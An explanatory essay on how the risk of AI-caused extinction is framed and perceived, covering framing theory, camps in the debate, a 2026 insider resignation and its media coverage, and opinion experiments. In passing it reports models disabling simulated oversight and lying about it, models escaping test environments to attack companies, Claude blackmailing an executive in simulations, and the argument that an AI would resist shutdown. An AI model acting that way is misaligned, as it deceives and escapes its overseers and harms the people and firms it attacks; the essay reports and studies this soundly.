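# Public perceptions of AI as an existential threat: how the risk is framed and how opinion divides

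## What the warning says and what it means to frame it

Some leading experts on artificial intelligence (AI) warn that advanced versions of it could kill every human being or permanently end human control over the future. For years the warning circulated mainly among philosophers and a small part of the computing world. It now appears regularly in news coverage and opinion polls, and those who repeat it include the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other experts think the warning is false, a distraction, or a sales pitch. The public's view of the warning depends partly on the danger itself and partly on how speakers present it, and the two are easy to confuse.

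### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. By this definition, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, such as an endless tyranny.

Public debate mostly leaves out the part of the definition that covers outcomes humanity would survive. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" more or less interchangeably, usually with extinction as the worst case in mind. They propose that "existential risk" in this debate should mean the risk of human extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary —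 they're plural*, note that researchers who study present-day harms also call a risk existential when it threatens the existence of a particular person or community. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether AI is an "existential" threat because they define the word differently.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The warning is about what happens if someone builds such a system, so it doesn't depend on one already existing. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. People disagree about whose intentions should count, and whether to go by their stated wishes or their real interests. A system that did what a dictator intended would be aligned with the dictator but disastrous for everyone else.

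### Two routes to catastrophe

"AI could kill us all" can mean two things: people might use AI to do something terrible, or an AI system might pursue its own goals and people couldn't stop it. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways the human race might end already had separate entries for a doomsday virus made by "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" and for a badly programmed superintelligence.

The virus on that list did not need AI. In the misuse scenario, AI provides expertise to people who lack it. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used an AI system built to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. Making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, and chemical weapons do not threaten the whole species. The extinction scenario involves engineered pathogens, which spread by themselves.

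An AI system could help people make biological or chemical weapons without being superintelligent or having aims of its own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is hard to assess how much the practical difficulties of making such a weapon still hold people back. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has contributors from 13 countries, described models that beat PhD-level experts on some tests of these abilities and had safeguards that users could consistently get around.

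The story about AI's own goals is the more prominent one in the literature, and harder to believe on first hearing. Swoboda and colleagues lay it out roughly like this:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. An AI system may likewise end up pursuing something its makers never meant.
2. Almost any final goal makes certain intermediate goals useful, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping the goal unchanged. The name for this idea is instrumental convergence.
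3. An AI system that is good at improving AI can improve itself, and each improvement helps with the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. It ends in superintelligence.
4. People notice that the system is not doing what they intended and try to correct it or shut it down. Because a shutdown would defeat its goal, the system resists.
5. A superintelligent system can anticipate and outmanoeuvre its opponents, so people never regain control.

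The argument does not require machines to be malicious or conscious. In Bostrom's illustration, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The argument also does not depend entirely on an intelligence explosion, since human engineers could reach superintelligence more slowly through ordinary research.

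Sceptics dispute different steps in the argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The usual reply is that a system could understand what people value without acting on it. This is one of the deeper disagreements in the debate, because someone who expects an intelligent system to be decent will find the rest of the argument unconvincing however fast the technology improves.

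The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risk of losing control of AI into three conditions that researchers can test. An AI system would need the capabilities to undermine oversight, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Laboratory studies have found some evidence of the first two. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done, though the instruction presumably explains much of this behavior. The report judged that systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks. Its evidence stops in December 2025, and AI agents have become much better at long tasks since then.

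More recent assessments differ. The Singapore document treats behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning and as an existing practical obstacle to safety testing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak but still recommends continued monitoring. These positions are closer than they seem, because warning signs can be real even while the evidence for the full scenario is weak.

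The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, where a system works against its overseers, from a passive kind, where people hand so many decisions to AI that they no longer direct what happens. The passive kind would happen more slowly, without anyone misusing AI or a system turning against people.

Conflating the routes matters because they call for different remedies. If the danger is terrorists, it helps to keep powerful models in the hands of responsible companies and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. If the danger is a system that its own makers cannot control, the trouble can start inside a well-intentioned company with excellent security. Agreeing that AI could kill us all does not show which of these dangers a person fears.

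### What a frame does

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. The communication scholar Robert Entman proposed this definition in *Framing* (1993) to clarify a term that several disciplines used loosely. His main example was American news during the Cold War. Reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels' aggression, and presented American support for the other side as the solution. One sentence can perform several of these four functions, and a text may leave some out. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, because most people do not look for the missing explanation.

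Entman's evidence that presentation changes minds came from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72% chose the certain option when it was described this way, but only 22% chose it when the researchers described it as 400 people dying.

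That result applies only partly to AI. The two descriptions of the disease programmes were arithmetically identical, so the wording alone must have produced the difference, but people who talk about AI in different ways usually disagree about the facts as well. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers, because they bring their own convictions to the text.

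On its own, the sentence "AI could kill us all" defines a problem and partly identifies a cause. It doesn't specify how likely this is, when or how it would happen, who is to blame or what should be done. The speaker supplies the rest, and the table shows how three typical speakers might do so.

| Speaker | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried researcher | Systems that no one can control | Developers moving faster than the science of alignment | It is reckless to gamble with everyone's life | International limits, as with nuclear weapons |
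| Critic of present harms | A speculative danger crowds out the injuries AI causes today | Companies that profit when their product sounds all-powerful | The alarm is self-serving, and people with little power pay for it | Rules against bias, surveillance and misinformation now |
| Advocate of faster development | Fear holds back a useful technology, or a rival gets it first | Alarmists, and the regulators who listen to them | Delay has victims too | Build faster, with light rules |

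These are composites, and real speakers don't fit them exactly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, comes close to the worried researcher. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he called for global action on the scale of past cooperation against nuclear war. But he also listed misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, which the critic would want to hear. The critic quotes the sentence to object to it, usually with the Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI does now.

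Advocates of faster development can dismiss the warning, or they can accept its first half, that AI will be enormously powerful, and draw the opposite conclusion. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes how this can happen to someone else's warning. A researcher says that superintelligence is coming and that governments therefore need strict rules. As the message spreads, the call for rules drops out, and investors hear an opportunity. The paper's best-known example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down, with a critical part in the decision to start the company. That example is an anecdote, and although the paper analyses hundreds of thousands of newspaper articles, more than a million social media posts and 57 interviews, it does not measure whether frames change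 the course of AI development.

### From a long book to a single sentence

The worry is as old as the field. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised versions of it, as did Good. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is its most influential modern statement, but the book's length and abstraction kept most of the public from reading it.

The warning reached a new audience in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter collected more than 30,000 signatures. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google and began warning about AI in public. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single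 22-word sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories that day, including Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

Judged by Entman's four functions, the statement is carefully written. It names the problem and, in very general terms, a remedy, and its comparison with nuclear war conveys how seriously to take the problem. It leaves out the cause, with no explanation of how AI could lead to extinction and no mention of the companies whose chief executives signed it. These omissions are probably part of why so many different people could sign.

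Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, by contrast, left out the "could" when they titled their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title presents building the technology as the cause, whoever does it, and clearly implies that the remedy is not to build it. In September 2026, a resignation from inside the industry brought the warning to a much larger public.

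### More than two camps

Journalists and people online often sort opinion into "doomers", who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and "boosters", who want more of it sooner. These labels use a single scale for at least two questions: how dangerous advanced AI will be and how fast anyone should build it.

Some people in the debate don't fit the labels "booster" or "doomer". Some of the pause letter's sharpest critics were researchers who had spent years documenting the harm AI does. They shared the boosters' view that talk of extinction was speculative, but wanted tighter control of the companies, as doomers do. The chief executives who signed the May statement are also hard to classify, since they warn of extinction while running the firms that build the technology. Supporters of "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, take the dangers seriously and try to speed up protective technologies in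 particular. Many open-source developers worry less about AI escaping human control than about a handful of companies owning all the powerful systems.

Bristow and colleagues argued more generally that there are more than two camps, although they were writing about a different pair. They challenged the supposed war between "Ethics", the camp associated with present harms, and "Alignment", the camp associated with extinction. They found much common ground between the two, including distrust of technology companies and support for many of the same policies. They also listed groups that fit neither stereotype, including "e/acc" (effective accelerationists, who favour rapid development on principle), security professionals, regulators and people in poorer countries. Members of the same camp, they noted, disagree about questions such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether openly released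 models are dangerous, and whether companies benefit from talk of extinction.

Their essay shows that people who work on AI hold many combinations of views, but it gives no estimate of how common each one is, either among them or among the general public. The interviews by Anthis and colleagues also suggest why the two-camp picture persists. When the AI professionals they interviewed discussed moral questions at all, they tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. The 44 interviewees were English speakers recruited through LinkedIn, and half lived in the United States, so the pattern may not hold more widely. But people with mixed views might well talk as though there were two sides, particularly when a reporter or pollster has offered them only two.

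## How a warning from inside the companies reached the general public

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, for about four months, at Anthropic. Better-known people had been giving much the same warning for years, but his was on national television within a day, and senators from both parties were responding to it.

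### From a post on X to Congress

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of their test environments and into real computer systems. In one of these incidents, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. On 26 August, Sykes (2026) responded in *The AI Reckoning Is Upon Us* to "yet another apocalyptic warning", this one from Bill Gates.

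Another AI story broke before Coxon's resignation that Tuesday. In the early hours, people on X began sharing the news that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved a famous prize problem about the equations of fluid flow (Josh of Arc, 2026, *What the Hell Happened This Week?*). Much of the early talk exaggerated how much of the problem the result settled. While briefing reporters on the mathematics that day, OpenAI also told them it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

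Coxon posted his thread that evening, and within hours Revkin (2026) reproduced all of it in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. The thread supplied the parts of the frame that the one-sentence statement of 2023 had left out. Coxon identified the problem as self-improving superintelligence, which he said the people building it believe "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He blamed a race to build it. Many staff at OpenAI, he wrote, had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but thought they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. His moral judgement was that this is "a hubristic gamble". As remedies he suggested agreements between American companies to slow down and, to prevent a global race, possibly a temporary ban on making models more capable.

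He addressed the last post in the thread to researchers at the companies, urging them to call for different conditions. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that the warning left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The complaint is fair for ordinary readers, since only companies or governments could carry out the remedies in the thread.

According to The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria*, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive on the resignation just before 8 p.m. Eastern time, around the time the posts went up. So at least one national newspaper must have had the story in advance.

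Anthropic's own staff then responded publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied to Coxon the same evening: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. According to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), he called the risk from existing models "low" in the same reply and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

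By Wednesday morning the story was international. Chivers (2026) published *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* at 6:33 a.m. Eastern time, and The Straits Times in Singapore ran an Agence France-Presse report as *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). That evening PBS News Hour aired a seven-minute segment, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Coxon's post had passed 110 million views that day, and Forlini put the count above 150 million on Thursday afternoon. X counts a view when it displays a post to someone and can count the same person more than once, so these figures overstate the number of readers. The Associated Press report, which Fortune ran as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), nevertheless gave the early figure as "more than 100 million people".

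Politicians reacted on the Wednesday too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) collected the first responses in Washington:

- Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first".
- Representative Ted Lieu, also a Democrat, renewed his push for a bipartisan AI "kill switch".
- Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who was already sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators the following week.
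- Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails.

In Britain, within about two days, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

The heads of the companies seem to have responded last. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had answered the Associated Press by Thursday morning. By Sunday 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Amodei had also published an essay on slowing the pace of development. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a secondary account, dates the essay to 12 September and lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among its endorsers. It dates President Trump's first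 dismissal of the worry to 11 September.

By then the reaction itself had become news. A Wall Street Journal article published that weekend, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026), described worries that had "reached a boil inside the office and around the dinner table". The writer Claire Berlinski, however, sharing Josh of Arc's post, called the reaction "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress.

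### Why this warning travelled

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) is the most systematic attempt at an explanation. Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article. The table lists the episodes that the article compares, along with the 2023 extinction statement.

| Warning | Who gave it | Circumstances | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
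| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, on leaving Google | ChatGPT was new and data centres were not a political issue | No view count |
| 30 May 2023 | Signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk*, including serving chief executives | As above | Extensive press coverage |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI | Six months before a presidential election | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic | Opinion was just turning against data centres | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
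| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers | OpenAI models had escaped a test environment; midterm elections three months away | No view count |
| September 2026 | Coxon, backed by serving colleagues | More incidents, the mathematical result, midterms eight weeks away | More than 150 million views in two days |

The claim had reached the public before September 2026. Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's AI panic, recalls that the extinction statement was launched in The New York Times and got extensive coverage. Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours declared at the time that extinction fears had "largely won the public debate". It remains to explain why one post reached so many people in September 2026 and why politicians of both parties took it up so quickly.

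Most commentators said the warning reached the general public because current employees endorsed it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive", and Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation. A company can dismiss a disgruntled former employee more easily than the head of its own alignment team.

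Still, people working at the companies had spoken out before. Chief executives signed the 2023 statement, and over a thousand people signed the July letter, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. If support from insiders were enough, the July letter should have drawn more attention. This exchange may have spread because it was more personal, with one researcher leaving and a senior colleague who was staying publicly agreeing with him. The view counts can't confirm this, because the earliest ones that reporters noted date from after Hubinger's reply.

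Coxon gave no probability, so the specific number can't directly explain why people shared his post. A figure of this size wasn't new either. Lichtenberg notes that Hinton had put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

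The number shaped the news. Several outlets put it in their headlines, including CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), and Fox Business, in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026). But the Associated Press report contained no percentage. The number and the most senior endorsement came in the same reply, so the coverage doesn't show how much each contributed.

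Good circumstantial evidence links security incidents to public unease. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot, and Marks pointed to models that had hacked into real companies without being asked to. Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reported Hubinger's estimate and, in the next sentence, a fourth security incident that Anthropic had just disclosed. Readers who had seen those stories did not have to take the idea of an uncontrolled AI system entirely on trust, as Hinton's audience had to in 2023.

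Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of respondents in polls by Gallup and by The Economist with YouGov opposed having one in their own area. But much of that opposition concerns electricity bills, which have little to do with extinction. Anger over power bills may well make people more willing to believe that AI companies are reckless in general, but the polls Lichtenberg cites do not show that this happened.

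The mathematics news made Coxon's line about systems that could "revolutionize any field overnight" sound less like science fiction. It broke on the same day as the post, so there is no way to know what effect the post would have had without it.

**The coming elections** help explain how politicians responded to the post, but they could hardly have driven its spread on the first night, when it passed 100 million views before most politicians had commented. Axios described AI companies as afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the vote. Yet an approaching election does not by itself make politicians care about this subject, since Leike resigned six months before a presidential election and no comparable response followed. By 2026, politicians had also watched voters turn against data centres.

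Two other differences get less attention. The first is that Coxon told readers they might die, and roughly when, while the quoted line from Leike's post complains about a company's priorities, with safety taking "a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg nevertheless calls the two posts "nearly identical". The second is Anthropic's reputation as the careful company, which may have made Coxon's accusation more surprising, though Sharma also left Anthropic with a warning that the world was "in peril" and reached about a million views.

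Coxon's warning may also have spread partly by luck. Lichtenberg cites the availability cascade, a concept from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they hear it repeated, so they repeat it themselves, and others then hear it more often. In a related process, the information cascade, people who see many others endorsing something go along with them instead of judging it for themselves. Either can start from something trivial, such as which accounts happened to share a post in its first hour. Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against what he said.

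Comparing the episodes can rule out some simple explanations, but it can't show how much each factor contributed, because there were only a handful of episodes and several things changed between each one and the next. Endorsement from inside the companies was not enough on its own, and neither was a number or an election. The combination of senior staff agreeing in public and an audience already uneasy about AI fits the record best. But that explanation is easy to construct afterwards, and few people seem to have predicted it.

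### How reporters handled expertise and probability

Coxon's central claim was about what people in the industry believe. His colleagues were well placed to confirm it, and did, but that does not show the belief is correct. Axios pointed out that staff at the big AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot observe. This early access should help them judge what the next model will be able to do, but it helps much less with forecasting human extinction, which nobody has practice doing. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, went further and argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, since most of their predictions have been wrong.

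News reports were imprecise about who the experts were. The headline on the Associated Press report in Fortune said Coxon left after "3 years of working at the lab", but according to the article he split those years between Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios called him a "low-level" employee of four months. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) put "AI researcher" in quotation marks. Both the flattering and the dismissive descriptions omit the useful detail that Coxon specialised in training models and Hubinger in making them safe. On PBS, the guest who discussed the warning was Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who had covered it. The segment's title described companies as "ignoring" the risks, whereas Coxon complained that Anthropic's staff understood them and carried on.

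The number was reported less accurately. People in the field call an estimate like Hubinger's a p(doom), the probability that a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. It is a measure of personal belief and can't be calculated from past cases, because there haven't been any. Hubinger marked his figure as personal, and the CBS and Fox Business headlines kept both the "more than" and the attribution to a researcher. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) omitted the "more than", and its summary added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is missing from the words other outlets quoted. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said the researchers acknowledged a "non-zero chance", a phrase that fits almost any risk, however small.

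The dates also changed as the warning spread. Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", which is about four years away at most, while Hubinger wrote of "the next decade", which runs to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by attributing a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade" to all three researchers, and paddo attached the same phrase to Hubinger's 10%. This cuts Hubinger's timeframe by more than half and makes his estimate much more alarming.

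Some reports handled this better. The Straits Times and PinkNews both included Hubinger's view that the risk from current models is low, and eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* made the same distinction for Coxon. Nolan's comparison with the 2022 survey was especially useful because it showed that Hubinger's figure was not far out of line with other researchers' estimates, though agreement among researchers does not make an estimate accurate.

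Critics were harsh about the press coverage as a whole. Hugh Linehan (2026) complained in his Irish Times column of 22 September, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that it "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Jones (2026), writing for the British campaign group Pull the Plug in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, said that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought anxiety about AI was rational but called the conversation of the previous ten days "absurd and irresponsible".

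In their reports, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse attributed the predictions to the people who had made them. They did not claim that software had gained human-level awareness or was about to kill everybody, so Bode (2026) overstated the case in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* by accusing the press of telling the public both.

Jones has a stronger case. Reporters did quote sceptics, but often on whether the warning was sincere. PinkNews quoted the computer scientist Wendy Hall's suggestion that some of the messaging might be "PR and marketing", and the Associated Press mentioned the same suspicion along with Coxon's denial. Readers of both reports would learn that people disputed the speakers' motives, but not why Hubinger's estimate was above 10% rather than 1%, or what evidence would change it. The habit predates September. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical,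 helps build up the AI hype* summarised research suggesting that industry sources tend to lead reporting on AI and that journalists often take their claims at face value. Coxon and Hubinger were also industry sources, although they were criticising the industry rather than promoting it.

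## How warnings are made persuasive and what experiments show

On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, the American magazine The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which advised readers to "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Within a few paragraphs, the article used most of the usual devices for amplifying a warning: a string of real incidents, a probability, an insider's confession, the image of a gamble, and a name for the people who disagree. The other common device is a comparison with nuclear weapons. All of these devices can inform readers, but they can also lead them to stronger conclusions than the evidence supports.

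### How the devices work

Futrelle quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, ">10% within the next decade". This is more informative than "AI could kill us all", which could mean anything from a one-in-a-billion chance to near certainty. Readers can see that Hubinger considers the danger large and compare the estimate with other people's.

An estimate of the chance of human extinction can mislead people when they mistake it for a measured frequency, such as an airline's crash rate. A weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain is also a judgement, but anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days with that forecast. There is no such record for human extinction, so nobody can check whether a person who says 10% is better at forecasting it than a person who says 1%.

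Surveying many experts doesn't solve the problem. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kestin and Soares report a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. A speaker can accurately quote the mean to alarm people or the median to calm them. It's also unclear how much thought the typical respondent gave the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to work on AI safety. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal 2024 poll of Americans, estimates also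 varied with whether people typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button.

A confession persuades because it seems to harm the speaker's own interests. Futrelle calls Coxon's thread an "admission", and it has that form because Coxon, who trained these models, accuses two former employers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Readers learn what some of the people who build the systems think, which is hard to find out from outside. But they don't get a fair sample, because employees who see no danger have no reason to confess or resign over it.

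Coxon was also speaking to a public that already had doubts about the profession. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mostly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. That might make people more likely to believe an AI researcher who admits danger than one who offers reassurance, although the survey did not test this.

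One of the texts that Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave readers in an experiment for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* includes a nuclear comparison: AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The comparison conveys scale quickly. It also reminds people that governments have negotiated limits on a dangerous technology before, a useful reminder for anyone who thinks restraint is impossible.

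People have seen what nuclear weapons do, but nobody has comparable memories of an AI takeover. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected American opinion and policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that it worked because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and because millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The nuclear comparison also suits AI in the hands of a terrorist much better than an AI system that its makers cannot control, because a bomb goes off when its owner wants it to.

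Coxon's image of a gamble conveys a moral point, that the people whose lives are at stake never agreed to the bet. It describes the danger less well, because a gambler usually knows the odds and can leave the table. Nobody knows the odds here, and by Coxon's account, people at Anthropic thought leaving would only let someone less responsible win.

Futrelle compares the incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one is "far more likely to signal that you've got an infestation". The comparison fits the summer's record, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed other attacks after the one on Hugging Face. Finding more hacks is good evidence that hacks are common and that companies don't notice all of them at once, but it doesn't show that one of them will grow into the end of humanity. Futrelle also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, as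 saying that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. The words "feels like" mark this as an impression, but the percentage makes it look like a measurement. Nobody has a way to measure how close an attack is to a takeover.

Word choice matters too. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* reports one commentator's argument that the incident was less an "escape" than a "lab leak". "Escape" suggests a prisoner who wanted to get out, whereas a leak "puts the responsibility on those that failed to prevent it". People who read "escape" will probably worry about the machine, while those who read "lab leak" will probably worry about the company.

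Futrelle's headline also uses the word "deniers", which in arguments about the Holocaust and climate change means people who reject historical records or scientific measurements. The word would fit someone who insisted that AI agents never break out of their tests, because the companies have reported that they do. But plenty of people accept those reports and still think extinction very unlikely. Calling them deniers presents a disagreement about a forecast as a refusal to face facts, since no measurements prove them wrong and the experts' own estimates differ widely.

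Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Transformer also quotes, approached the same sceptics differently. He granted that they "may have had a point" while the problem was still unclear but told them that it was now "extremely clear", which lets them change their minds without conceding that they were foolish. He added that accepting the risk did not commit anyone to a particular bill, whereas The Nation's "be afraid, and regulate" ties the warning to a remedy.

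### Whether a warning changes minds

Hou and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Of these, 97 read a packet that the researchers named "Doomsday", which contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published pieces: the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, The New York Times' 2023 report on Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive. Because these participants read the nuclear comparison, an insider's regrets and an account of something close to an incident together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

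Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers report the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a change means the answers are ten times as likely if the reading changed opinion as if it did not, and a factor of 10 in favour of no change means the reverse. Researchers commonly treat factors below about 3 as inconclusive.

| Opinion | Bayes factor | What happened after the reading |
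|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | 147,324 for a change | Views became less positive |
| How well testing can make AI safe | 36.87 for a change | Confidence fell |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer for harm | 3.27 for no change | Rankings stayed about the same |
| Responsibility of the user for harm | 4.83 for no change | Rankings stayed about the same |
| Whether AI will replace human workers | 7.01 for no change | Views stayed about the same |
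| Whether humans may lose control of AI | Inconclusive | Unclear |

The enormous figure in the first row measures how certain the change is, not how large it was. There is also reason to trust that row more than the second. For safety testing, loss of control and responsibility, participants answered one set of questions before the reading and a different set afterwards, and everyone got the sets in the same order. If the later questions about safety testing drew gloomier answers regardless of the reading, the result would look like an effect of the articles. The question about society avoids this problem because it was a single item. But for every row, the researchers looked only at change within the Doomsday group and did not subtract any change among people who read neutral articles. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected of them.

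The inconclusive result on loss of control is surprising because the packet dealt with that subject directly. But with 97 readers and a changing set of questions, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect from the reading.

The result on responsibility also does not show whom readers would blame for a catastrophe. Participants ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer and the AI system in short stories about harm from a particular use of AI, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. People can become much more pessimistic about AI without changing their minds about who is responsible in such cases.

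Kestin and Soares measured opinion before and after a live event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised the book's argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed the same anonymous survey both times.

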